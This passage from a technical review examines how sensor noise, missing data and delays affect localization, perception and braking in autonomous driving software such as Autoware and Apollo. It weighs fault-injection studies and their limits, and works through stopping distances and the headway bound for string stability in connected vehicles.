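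Matos and colleagues ran the gyroscope noise test 25 extra times because its outcome varied from run to run.

Noisy gyroscope readings did more harm than missing ones. When the readings stopped, Autoware's filter kept working with frequent corrections from lidar map matching. When they were noisy, the filter kept using them, and each one turned the estimated heading the wrong way until the next lidar match, so the van swerved from side to side.

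Lidar showed the opposite pattern. Severe noise made the van stop safely without finishing its trip, but when lidar data was lost completely, the van kept driving until it hit a vehicle or pedestrian. Missing data is one of the easiest faults to detect, so a check that halted the van when lidar messages stopped arriving might have prevented these collisions.

The lidar collisions are weak evidence about localization, because Autoware also used the lidar to detect other road users. Without it, the van lost its main source of position data and its only way to detect pedestrians. Corrupting the lidar data used for map matching, but not the data used for object detection, would separate the two effects.

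Autoware tolerated the satellite faults because lidar matches dominated its position estimate, as in the numerical example above. The noise was probably stronger than intended, because Matos and colleagues describe their 0.0002° setting as about 10 m, but 0.0002° of latitude is about 22 m. They caution that satellite positioning could matter more on open highways and in other places where the lidar has little to match. They never tested a satellite fault together with poor map matching, so their results do not show how Autoware handles both at once.

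Five successful runs are also limited evidence. Even if the runs were independent, the failure rate could be as high as 45 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The 15 runs with silent inertial faults are listed under three kinds of data, but they may all have tested the same fault, because the injector silences the inertial unit's whole data stream. None of the runs included a delay.

### Would another driving stack give the same ranking?

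In the reviews and replies that the journal published, one reviewer objected that which faults were dangerous (lidar and gyroscope) and which were harmless (satellite and accelerometer) depends on the software under test, not on the injection tool. The reviewer added that Autoware is a framework whose methods can change, so even "Autoware tolerates satellite faults" would be too general. Matos and colleagues agreed and revised the article to attribute the results to the configuration they tested.

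An older experiment shows how much the configuration matters. In *Fault Injection method for Safety and Controllability Evaluation of Automated Driving* (2017), Uriagereka, Lattarulo and colleagues simulated a small urban car that steered using a high-precision satellite receiver and an inertial unit, with no lidar map to fall back on. As the car took a bend at an intersection at no more than 45 km/h, they injected satellite faults of different durations to find how long it could tolerate one before it strayed more than 0.655 m from its path or its steering reached its limit. The 0.655 m was the space on each side of the 1.19 m wide car in a 2.5 m lane.

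The racing car tolerated a permanent satellite fault for only 177 ms, during which it would travel 2.2 m at 45 km/h. Uriagereka and colleagues assumed that a human driver would need about a second to take over, far too long to help. Autoware completed its route with no satellite data. The two experiments differ in more than localization, but Autoware's result clearly does not apply to a car that depends on satellite fixes.

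The reviewer also asked for a comparison with real vehicle data, which Matos and colleagues left to future work. Without that comparison, their results are more useful for finding weaknesses in this version of Autoware than for estimating how often a sensor fault would cause a crash.

### A racing car at 270 km/h

A racing car has little time to correct a late position estimate. *er.autopilot 1.0* (2023) describes an earlier version of the racing software that Lambertini and colleagues tested, and gives a top speed of about 300 km/h. At that speed, the car moves 0.83 m between updates of its control software, which runs 100 times a second. The team processed raw satellite data itself and added lidar localization in case the satellite signal failed.

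Lambertini and colleagues tested a similar failure in their simulated overtaking maneuver. The car started at 270 km/h (75 m/s) on the Las Vegas oval, 100 m behind an opponent traveling at 220 km/h. As it began to overtake, it lost all satellite and optical measurements. In both versions of the test, the inertial data arrived 100 ms late. Only the delay of the lidar-based position estimate changed:

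| Delay of lidar-based estimate | Distance traveled in that time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 7.5 m | Swayed slightly, passed the opponent and stopped safely |
| 500 ms | 37.5 m | Hit the opponent and left the track |

With the longer delay, the software placed the car 37.5 m behind its true position along the track, if it treated the estimate as current. In a bend, this also causes a sideways error. On a curve with a radius of 200 m, for example, a point 37.5 m back along the track lies about 3.5 m to the side of the line along which the car is now heading. The actual error may have been larger, because Lambertini and colleagues report that the localization software failed to determine the car's position at all. Late positions can also make the steering overshoot, as in the lane-keeping experiments.

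The 500 ms test made the position estimate older and also introduced a 0.4 s gap between the inertial and lidar-based data, during which the car traveled 30 m. In the 100 ms test, both sources were equally late, so they described the same moment. The crash could have come from the older position, the disagreement between the two sources, or both. A run with both sources delayed by 500 ms would help separate these explanations.

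The test measured the effect of delay at only two points, so it doesn't show how performance degrades between them. The car's limit could be 150 ms, or 11 m of travel, or it could be 450 ms, or 34 m. Lambertini and colleagues suggest increasing the severity in steps to find it. Assuming a straight line between the two points would be risky, because even if position error grows steadily with delay, crashes can rise suddenly once that error exceeds the available space. In simulations of a small drone, *Fusion of Visual-Inertial Odometry with LiDAR Relative Localization for Cooperative Guidance* (2023) found that position error grew linearly with the delay of the lidar detections, from 0.09 m at 0.12 s to 2.10 m at 1.91 s.

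The racing simulator also doesn't generate lidar data yet, so the test delayed a substitute for the lidar-based estimate. The real matching software might have failed earlier, later or in another way.

A real race provides some evidence that such faults occur. On April 27, 2024, the team's car lost its inertial data for 400 ms as it entered a turn at the Yas Marina circuit in Abu Dhabi. The team did not use satellite positioning there because the signal was poor. The lidar-based position estimate, which also relies on inertial data, moved off the track. The software detected the problem, dropped that estimate, and used a model of the car's motion to stop safely.

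Lambertini and colleagues later recreated the fault in simulation to see what would have happened if the car had kept going. The car could drive for a while without the lidar-based estimate, and its estimated position stayed close to its true position. It stopped when the estimate's variance exceeded the safety threshold of 0.03 m², a standard error of about 17 cm. If the lidar-based estimate had recovered before then, the car could have stayed in the race.

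This kind of threshold works best for missing data, because a filter's uncertainty estimate grows when corrections stop arriving. If data arrive late and the filter treats them as current, the estimate stays low, and the car could be several meters from its estimated position without triggering the stop. Detecting the lag requires checking timestamps or comparing the position with a source that does not share the delay.

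### Does injected noise resemble real noise?

Matos and colleagues drew their satellite errors from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. They acknowledge that, unlike their simulated errors, real errors in cities are sometimes very large because buildings reflect or block the signals. Real errors can also persist from one fix to the next. The 105 bad fixes in Kharwar's recording were all wrong by a similar amount over 24 s, which independent Gaussian errors would almost never produce.

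Mahajan, Unjhawala and colleagues compared simulated sensors with real ones in *Quantifying the Sim2real Gap for GPS and IMU Sensors* (2024). They drove a one-sixth scale vehicle through 40 real tests along straight lines, circles and half-sine curves (single arches), then repeated the maneuvers in simulation. They passed both sets of data through robot_localization and compared the errors in its speed estimates, rather than the raw readings. Their score combines differences in the size of those errors and in how they vary over time, with zero meaning a perfect match.

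| Simulated satellite errors | Uncertainty given to the filter | Difference from real tests |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian | Zero | 0.155 |
| Independent Gaussian | Modeled | 0.063 |
| Random walk | Zero | 0.043 |
| Random walk | Modeled | 0.048 |
| None | Modeled | 0.039 |

In the random-walk model, the error drifts gradually and a restoring force keeps it from growing too large. This model matched the real tests much better than independent Gaussian errors did. Part of the Gaussian model's poor score came from setting the uncertainty of the fixes to zero, which made the filter follow every jump. With a realistic uncertainty, the difference from the real tests fell by more than half. The simulated inertial sensors performed well. When Mahajan and colleagues combined them with real satellite data, the difference was only 0.021.

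Independent errors can make a test too hard or too easy, depending on what the software does with the fixes. If it calculates speed from two fixes 0.1 s apart, each with an independent error of 3 cm, the speed will be off by about 0.4 m/s, whereas a slowly drifting error of the same size would almost cancel between the two fixes. Drifting errors are harder to handle when estimating position, because a filter can average out independent errors over many fixes but will follow a drift. Autoware's success with 22 m of independent noise is therefore weak evidence that it could handle a smaller error that lasted several seconds, particularly when lidar matching is poor.

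In their comparison, Mahajan and colleagues used a receiver accurate to about 3 cm, which helps explain why a model with no position errors matched it so well. They tested speed estimates rather than position estimates, drove in open areas, and did not include CARLA's sensor models. Their results show that the pattern of the errors matters, but not which pattern is most realistic for a car among tall buildings.

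The severe gyroscope noise in the Autoware tests was much larger than normal. Matos and colleagues defined severe noise as a deviation of 5 to 50 percent, while ordinary gyroscopes have errors of about 0.01 to 0.05° per second. For a van turning at 20° per second, a 50 percent error is 10° per second, at least 200 times the normal error. The 30 failed runs therefore show that Autoware needs to detect a broken gyroscope. They do not suggest that normal noise is dangerous, and all five runs with normal noise succeeded.

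Injected delays can also be unrealistic. Lambertini and colleagues held the delay constant in the overtaking test, but the fault in the real race was a single 400 ms gap. In *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing*, Maghsoumi and Fallah (2026) argue that rare long delays often affect stability more than the average delay does, and that racing teams should report the full delay distribution, including the 95th and 99th percentiles. The race fault supports their argument, since one 400 ms gap would add less than a millisecond to the average delay over a ten-minute run.

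Maghsoumi and Fallah also argue that errors in the vehicle model, late position estimates and irregular computing times can together destabilize a car, even when each seems acceptable alone. They did not test this experimentally. Their graph, which shows stability falling steeply as delay increases, is a conceptual drawing, so engineers cannot use it to set a delay limit. A test that injected occasional gaps of different lengths, with and without satellite fixes, would measure the effects of the kind of fault the racing team encountered.

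## Camera and lidar data that arrive late or out of step

In the racing test, two sources of position data described the car at moments 0.4 s apart. A similar mismatch can occur between the camera and lidar data that a car uses to detect other road users. Software combines the two because a camera shows color and texture, which help identify an object, while lidar measures its distance. This works only if both sensors recorded the object in the same place. Suppose both run at 10 Hz and the software pairs an image with the lidar scan from one frame earlier. A car crossing the road at 15 m/s moves 1.5 m in the 0.1 s between them, so its lidar points land 1.5 m behind it in the image. The software may then put the car in the wrong place, detect it as two objects or miss it.

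### How software pairs an image with a lidar scan

Cameras typically capture 30 to 60 frames per second and lidar 10 to 20, according to Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*. Few images therefore have a scan from exactly the same moment. A widely used rule takes an image's timestamp, t_C, finds the lidar scan with the nearest timestamp, t_L, and accepts the pair if

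|t_C − t_L| ≤ τ

Shahriar and colleagues' test bench used a tolerance τ of 0.1 s, so the rule could accept a pair of readings even if the crossing car had moved 1.5 m between them.

The rule compares timestamps without checking whether the contents agree. If the lidar's clock is 0.1 s off, an image and a scan can have identical timestamps and still show the crossing car in two places. The rule also ignores age, so an image and a scan from the same moment match perfectly even if both are half a second old.

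Even with accurate clocks, one scan from a spinning lidar shows different objects at different moments, because a lidar running at 10 Hz takes 0.1 s to complete a turn. *CATS-V2V* (2025), a collection of real recordings from cooperating vehicles, compares ways of matching such scans with images. It scores them by overlap, the area that two outlines of an object share divided by the total area they cover. Matching by timestamp alone gave an average overlap of 0.37. Using the average time of each object's lidar points, and moving those points to the time of the nearest image, raised it to 0.46. This is still modest, so timing was probably only one cause of the mismatch.

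### One late frame and the detection score

Shahriar and colleagues studied delay as a form of deliberate tampering, but a detector responds to an old scan in the same way whatever the cause. They delayed the images, the lidar scans or both in recorded drives by up to five frames, then ran existing models on the data. The table gives the detection score for cars, out of 100, which falls when a model misses cars, reports false ones or places them badly.

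| Model and recordings | Late by one frame | Car score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVXNet on KITTI | Nothing | 84.1 | |
| MVXNet on KITTI | Camera | Almost unchanged | |
| MVXNet on KITTI | Lidar | 9.7 | −88.5% |
| BEVFusion on nuScenes | Nothing | 88.8 | |
| BEVFusion on nuScenes | Camera | about 82 | −7.4% |
| BEVFusion on nuScenes | Lidar | 30.5 | −65.6% |
| BEVFusion on nuScenes | Both | 9.6 | −89.2% |

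The 88.5 percent drop in score that the paper highlights is for cars only and comes from MVXNet, an older design. The same delay cut MVXNet's score by 60.9 percent for pedestrians and 55.1 percent for cyclists. KITTI, a set of drives recorded in Karlsruhe, has about ten lidar scans per second, so one frame is about 0.1 s.

Despite a fall this large, the model may still have detected more than one car in ten, because KITTI's usual rule counts a detected car only if its box overlaps the true one by at least 70 percent. For a car 4.08 m long, an otherwise perfect box fails that test once it is 0.72 m too far forward or back. A relative speed of 7.2 m/s (26 km/h) causes that shift in 0.1 s. Lidar measures positions relative to the car that carries it, so even parked cars shift when that car is moving. Shahriar and colleagues found both misplaced boxes and missed objects. The score does not separate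 the two, although on the road a vehicle that appears a meter out of place is usually far less dangerous than one that does not appear at all.

The MVXNet results also suggest that the delay in the lidar data mattered more than the mismatch between the sensors. A late image and a late scan create the same 0.1 s mismatch, but only the late scan did serious harm. MVXNet takes positions mainly from lidar, so an old scan produces old positions.

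The BEVFusion results are the clearest evidence so far in these experiments that two delays can do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects. Late images alone lowered the score by 6.6 points, and late scans alone lowered it by 58.3. If the losses added, the score with both late would be about 24, but it was 9.6. The images and scans were both late by one frame, so they still matched each other, and the extra loss must come from the age of the data. Fresh images had apparently been making up for some of the late lidar data. An engineer who tested only late images would wrongly conclude that the detector hardly needed the camera.

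The size of this effect is hard to turn into a delay limit. The nuScenes lidar scans 20 times a second, but people labeled objects in only two scans from each second of recording, so a one-frame delay could be 0.05 s or 0.5 s, depending on whether the researchers counted every scan or only the labeled ones. The test also replayed recordings instead of running in closed loop.

The fusion detectors CMT and UniBEV also performed much worse in *AsyncBEV* (2026) when their images and lidar scans were 0.5 s apart. Adding a step that aligns the two sensors' data avoided much of that loss, and CMT then performed better at a 0.5 s offset than it had at 0.05 s without the step. Training the detectors on mismatched data also helped, though by different amounts. The alignment step, like Kharwar's correction for GPS lag, depends on accurate timestamps.

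### Why tracking depends on the order of frames

Tracking software links detections across frames so that it can follow the same car over time and work out its speed. Shahriar and colleagues tested one such model, MMF-JDT, on KITTI. Its tracking score falls when it misses objects, reports false ones or swaps identities. Images three frames (0.3 s) late cut the score for cars by 73 percent. The camera mattered more than the lidar in this test, perhaps because color and texture make it easier to recognize the same car again.

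Delaying both sensors by the same five frames reduced the score by 1.4 percent, while random delays of up to five frames reduced it by 60.5 percent. Irregular delays are harder for a tracker to handle because they distort a car's apparent speed as well as its position. For example, a car moving at 15 m/s covers 1.5 m between scans taken 0.1 s apart. If every scan is one frame late, the car appears 1.5 m behind its true position but still moves at 15 m/s. If only the second of three scans is one frame late, the car seems to stand still and then jump 3 m, so its apparent speed goes from zero to 30 m/s.

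A car at 15 m/s travels 7.5 m in 0.5 s, so a score that changes by only 1.4 percent under a constant delay of that length evidently depends little on how current the positions are. The small change therefore does not show that the delay is safe.

### Old lidar scans in Autoware

Shahriar and colleagues also ran Autoware in a simulated district of Tokyo and repeatedly replaced fresh lidar scans with old ones that carried current timestamps. In one case, the car did not detect an oncoming truck at an intersection and hit it head-on. In another, it braked hard for a vehicle that had already passed. The old scans also disturbed localization, and the car drifted out of its lane and into a curb.

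These individual demonstrations show how stale lidar data can affect a stack that has no other way to detect a truck. They do not establish a limit on delay, because they include neither a collision rate nor a series of increasing delays. They also do not test camera and lidar data that are out of step, because this version of Autoware detected vehicles by lidar and used its camera for traffic lights.

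In *SoK*, a survey of how sensor errors spread through driving software, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) give three rules that help explain such failures. An error in one sensor passes through fusion only if it outweighs the data from the other sensors. Tracking can turn an intermittent error into a continuous one, because the tracker keeps tracking an object between detections. Prediction then extends a position error into the future, so an object wrongly placed at a moderate distance can appear to be on a collision course.

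### Crowded scenes slow the software down

Data can also be late when every sensor and clock works correctly. Pham, Costa and colleagues (2025), in *ADPerf*, measured how long Apollo and Autoware took to detect objects. On a desktop-class computer, Apollo's lidar detection averaged 116 ms per scan, compared with 8 ms for camera detection and 4 ms for fusion. The time grew with the number of objects detected, n, roughly as

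time = 100.8 + 0.79n milliseconds

With 50 objects, this gives about 140 ms. In common test recordings, fewer than 0.3 percent of the nearly 300,000 scans that Apollo processed contained more than 50 detections, so an average over those recordings is a poor guide to a packed intersection.

If scans arrive faster than the software can process them and the software keeps them all, they form a queue that grows without limit. Queues can be long even when the software is slightly faster than the sensor. For irregular arrivals and processing times, a standard formula gives the average number of scans waiting or in progress as

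N = ρ/(1 − ρ)

where ρ is the arrival rate divided by the processing rate. With 10 scans arriving per second and a capacity of 10.5, ρ is 0.952 and N is 20. At 10 scans per second, each would take about two seconds to get through. Pham and colleagues obtained the same average of 20 in a simulation of Apollo. Their simulation let processing times vary more than the measured ones did, so it overstates the queue, but it shows why a detector that just keeps up on average has too little spare capacity.

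Apollo avoids a queue of lidar scans by processing only the newest one and discarding the rest. At 10 Hz, the newest scan is up to 100 ms old when the detector becomes free. If detection takes 116 ms, the result is between 116 and 216 ms old. A car at 15 m/s travels 1.7 to 3.2 m in that time. Dropping scans limits the age of the data but leaves gaps. When Pham and colleagues played back lidar data at 20 Hz, twice Apollo's default rate, Apollo dropped 52.7 percent of the scans. Its fusion step waits for a lidar result, so camera detections made during a gap can go unused.

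Autoware dropped 6.8 percent of its scans in simulation, and its detection took 128 ms on average. At that speed, a detector working on one scan at a time would drop about 22 percent of scans arriving every 100 ms. The measured drop rate and detection time may not cover the same processing steps, so the measured drop rate is safer to use.

### From dropped scans to a car that stops for good

Pham and colleagues then altered recorded lidar scans to slow the detectors that Apollo and Autoware use. Random points next to real objects slowed Apollo's PointPillars detector by up to 6.2 ms on average. Extra vehicles hardly affected it, but they slowed Autoware's CenterPoint by 11.5 ms and raised its share of dropped scans to 16.25 percent. The ranking of the two detectors therefore depends on whether a test adds random points or vehicles.

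To test how the delay affects trajectory prediction, the researchers removed the scans that each detector would have dropped and repeated the previous positions. They then compared the predicted paths of moving objects with predictions made from complete data. With PointPillars, added noise shifted the predicted paths by up to 0.24 m more on average and up to 0.34 m more at the final point. With CenterPoint, the increases were at most 0.06 m and 0.03 m, and were not statistically significant. These errors are small compared with the width of a lane. The detectors never lost more than two scans in a row, so the prediction software still had enough recent data.

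The effect on a complete system was much larger. In simulation, Autoware drove 60 m and changed lanes among eight vehicles in 30 s. After Pham and colleagues added four more vehicles, the share of scans that took more than 100 ms rose from 13.8 to 23 percent. The car stopped and never continued, even when it could have changed lanes safely.

The researchers found that when scans went missing, the tracker deleted some vehicles because it had not detected them for more than a second. The next scan brought them back as new objects with no history, so the software predicted their paths poorly. The predictions soon disagreed with the detected positions, which made the planner replan repeatedly. Replanning takes a lot of computation, so the car froze.

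At 10 Hz, a vehicle has to be missing from about ten scans in a row before the tracker deletes it. If each scan had an independent 23 percent chance of being late, ten late scans in a row would occur about four times in ten million. Either the late scans came in bursts, or something else also removed the vehicles. Bursts would explain why the earlier prediction test, with at most two missing scans in a row, showed so little harm. An engineer who records only the average drop rate can't tell bursts from scattered late scans.

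The added vehicles also made the traffic harder to drive in, which could have contributed to the stop. Pham and colleagues found that detection accuracy stayed about the same, which is evidence against a detection failure. Running the same traffic on a faster computer would test more directly whether the delay caused the stop.

### Rare long delays

Tail latency is the delay in the slowest few cycles. *COLA* (Liu, Wang and Zhao, 2023) studied it in old versions of Apollo and Autoware. Apollo 5.5 took 73.7 ms on average from sensor data to driving command and 203.2 ms at worst. Autoware 1.12.0 took 101.7 ms on average and 209.6 ms at worst. The gap between average and worst is more useful than the totals, which depend heavily on the software version and the computer. He and Shi's more recent measurement of Autoware, for example, averaged 522 ms.

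Liu and colleagues divide the time from a hazard to the car's decision into three parts:

t_reaction = t_sensor + t_module + t_bubble

The first part of the delay, t_sensor, is the wait until a sensor next records the scene, up to 100 ms for a 10 Hz lidar. The second is the computing time of each module, and the third is time spent waiting for earlier work to finish. Timing the software alone leaves out t_sensor. It also leaves out a delay that designers add deliberately. To avoid braking for false detections, fusion software often waits until it has detected a new object in several frames before acting on it.

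Liu and colleagues found that heavy traffic lengthened Apollo's prediction time by a factor of about 1.5 and its planning time by 1.8. The car is then slowest in the situations where it has the least time to react. To find out how much time it has, they delayed the control command in simulation until the car crashed:

| Situation | Speed | Distance | Delay at which the car crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
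| Vehicle ahead brakes | 20 km/h | 10.0 m | 622 ms |
| Vehicle ahead brakes | 35 km/h | 10.0 m | 411 ms |
| Vehicle cuts in | 25 km/h | 4.7 m | 236 ms |
| Hazard emerges from behind an obstruction | 25 km/h | 3.9 m | 160 ms |

Apollo's average delay of 73.7 ms is below all four limits, but its worst case of 203.2 ms exceeds the last one. A car with that software would avoid the hidden hazard on most runs but hit it if a slow cycle came at the wrong moment, a collision that a test using only the average delay would never produce.

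The researchers changed the software to process the nearest objects first when time was short, do some calculations in advance, and use idle processor time. Apollo's average delay fell by 29 percent and its worst-case delay by 39 percent, to 123.9 ms. In 329 simulated emergencies, the changes prevented about 93 percent of Apollo's crashes and 61 percent of Autoware's, but journeys with the modified Apollo took 6.4 percent longer. Because the average and worst-case delays fell together, the experiment does not establish how many crashes the long delays alone had caused.

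### Which sensor faults fusion absorbs

Sensor faults other than delay can also cause errors in fusion software. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* presents FADE, a tool that injected 16 camera faults and 8 lidar faults into Apollo. For each fault, FADE generated 100 simulated traffic scenarios and searched for the settings most likely to cause trouble. It counted a violation only if Apollo drove the same scenario correctly without the fault, a control that the earlier openpilot experiment lacked. Violations included collisions, blocking other traffic, speeding, running a red light and failing to arrive.

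| Fault | Scenarios with a violation, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Camera: mist on the lens | 0.2 |
| Camera: tilted or shifted | 0.6 each |
| Camera: raindrops | 10.2 |
| Camera: blur | 25.0 |
| Camera: overexposure | 28.1 |
| Camera: broken lens | 34.2 |
| Lidar: circuit noise | 51.0 |
| Lidar: lost beams | 60.8 |
| Lidar: strong light | 65.7 |
| Lidar: shifted | 90.6 |
| Lidar: tilted | 95.0 |

The figures are averages over ten repetitions. Fusion compensated for most of the mild camera faults but none of the lidar faults. The contrast is greatest for misalignment, partly because a lidar turned sideways by 1° misplaces an object 50 m away by 0.87 m, and Apollo takes its distances and positions mainly from lidar. A tilted camera produces a similar error in the image, but the lidar still supplies the correct position. For the same reason, late lidar data harmed the two detectors much more than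 late images did.

Lidar could not correct the effects of some camera faults because it does not measure the color of traffic lights. When a fault gave the image a reddish tint, Apollo classified green lights as red and stopped. With a yellowish tint, it classified yellow lights as green and drove through.

Like results from other searches for dangerous faults, these numbers do not estimate how often a fault on the road would cause a violation. Choosing fault settings at random produced fewer violations than searching for them. The results also depend on how severe the researchers allowed each fault to become. FADE's list of faults does not include late frames or wrong timestamps, so the results cannot show how much delay Apollo's fusion tolerates.

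FADE combined faults only when one cause, such as a bumpy road, sleet or strong light, would affect several parts at once. It did not combine faults with unrelated causes, such as a tilted lidar and a dirty lens. Strong light that overexposed the camera and disturbed the lidar caused many more violations, because neither sensor could fill in what the other had lost. That fits the BEVFusion result, but it is weaker evidence that the faults compounded. Separately, the two faults caused violations in 28.1 and 65.7 scenarios out of 100. These add up to 93.8, so the combined effect could exceed the sum by at most 6.2 scenarios. Milder faults would have allowed a larger difference.

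### Checks on a real vehicle

The FADE researchers then recreated five of the faults on a vehicle running Apollo 6.0. For each fault, they picked ten simulated violations and repeated the selection five times.

| Fault | How they recreated it | Violations that recurred, average |
|---|---|---|
| Covered lens | Paper sheets | 60% |
| Dirt on the lens | Colored confetti | 62% |
| Shifted lidar | Moved the mounting | 80% |
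| Tilted lidar | Turned the sensor | 82% |
| Strong light on both sensors | Bright flashlight | 92% |

Most of the simulated failures therefore also occurred on a real vehicle, and lidar faults again mattered more than camera faults. However, the vehicle tests used cardboard boxes in place of other road users, and a detector trained on cars and pedestrians may respond differently to a box. The researchers also report no vehicle runs without injected faults, so some of the violations might have occurred anyway.

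They also selected only cases that had failed in simulation, so the trials could not reveal dangerous faults that the simulator had missed. In an earlier comparison that Liu and colleagues cite, 62 percent of unsafe simulated runs led to real crashes, and 93 percent of safe ones were also safe in reality. The 7 percent that were safe only in simulation matter more for a safety margin, because a margin based on simulation alone would be too small in those cases.

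### Missing frames and computing faults on real computers

The *FaultGene* tests used real computers instead of a real vehicle, on a bench that *ADDT* (2025) describes. The published sensor results cover only missing camera frames, which is also how the bench counts frames that arrive too late. With the modular stack, the share of successful runs fell as follows:

| Frames missing | Following a vehicle | Overtaking |
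|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 97.1% |
| 2% | 99.6% | 87.5% |
| 5% | 97.9% | 73.8% |
| 10% | 94.2% | 54.6% |

With 2 to 10 percent of frames missing, the overtaking success rates are close to what they would be if the maneuver depended on about six particular frames and failed whenever one of them was missing. If a share p of frames were missing at random, the success rate would be (1 − p)⁶, which is 89, 74 and 53 percent when p is 2, 5 and 10 percent. The measured rate with 1 percent missing is higher than this formula predicts, and other explanations could also fit. But if a few moments decide the outcome, the timing of the missing frames matters, as it did for the single faults injected into Apollo.

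*FaultGene* also uses a language model to write new fault tests. These tests ranked the maneuvers in the same order at each drop rate from 2 to 10 percent, but at 10 percent the overtaking success rate was 62.3 percent instead of 54.6 percent. The generated tests are more useful for finding sensitive maneuvers than for setting a limit.

When the researchers flipped one, three or five bits in the perception, planning or control software, control faults did the most harm and perception faults the least. Gan and colleagues found a similar pattern in Autoware. Sharp turns were particularly vulnerable to control faults, and overtaking was the maneuver most sensitive to planning faults.

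*FaultGene* reports no results for shifted sensors or different lengths of delay, although the bench can inject both. It also reports no results for sensor and computing faults together. Researchers could use the bench to test this combination by dropping camera frames while flipping bits in the planning software, then comparing the success rate with the rates for each fault alone.

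## Brake delay and the shortest safe gap to the car ahead

Late or missing sensor data delays the decision to brake, and the brakes then take time to respond. Meanwhile, the car gets closer to a vehicle ahead that is already slowing down. The shortest safe gap therefore depends on both the brake delay and how soon the software detects that the vehicle ahead is braking.

### From brake command to deceleration

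After a brake command, the car begins to decelerate only after a short wait, called the pure delay. The deceleration then builds up gradually. The time constant is the time the deceleration takes, from the start of the build-up, to reach 63 percent of the commanded value.

*Platooning of Heterogeneous Vehicles with Actuation Delays* (de Haan, Redi and colleagues, 2024) gives a pure delay of 0.15 s and a time constant of 0.067 s for a full-size test car. The car therefore reaches 63 percent of the commanded deceleration after 0.22 s and 95 percent after about 0.35 s. At 25 m/s, the delay and the gradual response together would add 5.4 m to the stopping distance. These values may not apply to ordinary disc brakes, because the car braked using only its electric motor. Commercial cruise control may respond more slowly. *Why Anticipatory Sensing Matters in Commercial ACC Systems under Cut-In Scenarios*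 (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a time constant of 0.37 s in one set of simulation values.

The difference between a pure delay and a gradual build-up of braking force hardly affects a single stop, but it matters more when a car continually adjusts its speed to the vehicle ahead. A pure delay only makes rapid corrections late, while gradual build-up also weakens them.

Real vehicles fit neither description exactly. *Experimental study and modeling of the lower-level controller of automated vehicle* (2022) compared three models with measured accelerations. The typical error was 0.35 m/s² for the simple build-up model, 0.23 m/s² for a more detailed standard model and 0.20 m/s² for the paper's own model. The simple model also missed the peaks and troughs when the speed oscillated, which matters for the following-distance results below.

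Software can compensate for part of the brake delay because it has a record of the commands it has already sent. De Haan and colleagues tested a controller that predicts how those commands will change the car's speed and gap, then bases its next command on that prediction. They started with two cars at a standstill, one behind the other, changed the required gap, and recorded how the rear car adjusted. For seven seconds, the rear car moved almost exactly as the theory predicted. But the controller cannot predict what the car ahead will do during the delay, and the test did not include highway speeds or a longer line of cars.

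### Disturbances that grow from car to car

Suppose the first car in a line slows slightly. The second car responds a moment later, after the gap between them has shrunk, so it may have to brake harder than the first to restore the gap. If every car does the same, light braking at the front can bring cars farther back to a stop. A line of cars is string stable if a disturbance does not grow as it passes from one car to the next.

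Engineers usually measure the disturbance by the spacing error, the difference between a car's desired gap and its actual gap. A common rule for the desired gap is

desired gap = d + hv

where d is the gap at standstill, v the car's speed and h the time headway, which here excludes the standstill gap.

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap using the car's own sensors, often fails this requirement. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (2025) reviews road experiments. In one of them, every tested vehicle was string unstable at every setting, while in others, vehicles were unstable at short time gaps and behaved better at longer ones. *An Energy-Efficient Lyapunov-Based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Controller for Electric Vehicles* (2026) reports that in simulations of cars that exchange messages, disturbances grew along the line at a headway of 0.2 s but not at headways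 above 0.4 s.

### Why a string-stable car can still crash

A string-stable line of cars can still have a collision, because string stability requires only that spacing errors not grow from one car to the next. Suppose each car's error is 10 percent smaller than that of the car ahead. If the first follower should keep a gap of 24 m and its gap is 24 m too short, it hits the car ahead, even though the errors shrink behind it. A line can also be unstable without being close to a collision. If the first follower's error is 0.5 m and errors grow by 5 percent from car to car, the tenth follower's error is still only about 0.8 m, so none of the first ten followers is close to hitting the car ahead.

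In *Robust Safety for Mixed-Autonomy Traffic with Delays and Disturbances*, Zhao and Yu (2023) simulated a line of six cars. The second car was automated, with a 0.4 s delay between command and acceleration, and the rest were human-driven. All six were traveling at 20 m/s with gaps of 24 m when the front car braked at 5 m/s² for 3.5 s. The automated car's controller damped the disturbance as intended, and the last car slowed less than the first, but the automated car hit the front car.

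Zhao and Yu then added a safety filter, which overrides the controller when its command would make the gap too short. The filter prevented the collision by braking harder, but a version that ignored the delay failed to keep the car safe. The version that worked predicts the gap at the end of the delay, assuming the vehicle ahead keeps its current speed, then subtracts an allowance in case that vehicle brakes in the meantime. If the vehicle ahead can brake at up to b, the allowance for a delay τ is bτ²/2. With b = 5 m/s² and τ = 0.4 s, the allowance is 0.4 m, and doubling the delay quadruples it to 1.6 m.

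### The headway bound for cars that receive messages

A car that receives the acceleration of the vehicle ahead by radio can start to brake before its own sensors measure much change in the gap. Ma, Pagilla and Darbha (2024), in *Benefits of V2V communication in connected and autonomous vehicles*, calculated how much this shortens the headway needed for string stability. Their controller commands the acceleration

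u(t) = k·a_ahead(t − ℓ) − k_v(v − v_ahead) − k_p δ

where a_ahead is the received acceleration, ℓ the communication delay, v − v_ahead the speed difference and δ the spacing error, which is positive when the car is too close. The gains k, k_v and k_p set how strongly the car responds to each. The actual acceleration follows the command gradually, as in the brake model described earlier, with a time constant τ that Ma and colleagues call the actuation lag.

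To find the shortest headway, Ma and colleagues compared each car's spacing error with that of the car ahead for disturbances of every frequency. Against slow disturbances, the car has to respond strongly enough to keep its error from exceeding the one ahead. Against faster ones, too strong a response makes the error grow, because the response comes late. Two conditions together are enough to prevent growth:

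k_v + hk_p/2 ≥ (1 − k)/h

k_v + hk_p ≤ (1 − k²)/(2(τ + kℓ))

Since k_v + hk_p is larger than k_v + hk_p/2, both conditions can hold only if (1 − k)/h is smaller than (1 − k²)/(2(τ + kℓ)). The gain k has to be below 1, so dividing both expressions by 1 − k and rearranging gives the bound

h > 2(τ + kℓ)/(1 + k)

The derivation also requires h to exceed ℓ/2, but this matters only if the communication delay is more than four times the actuation lag.

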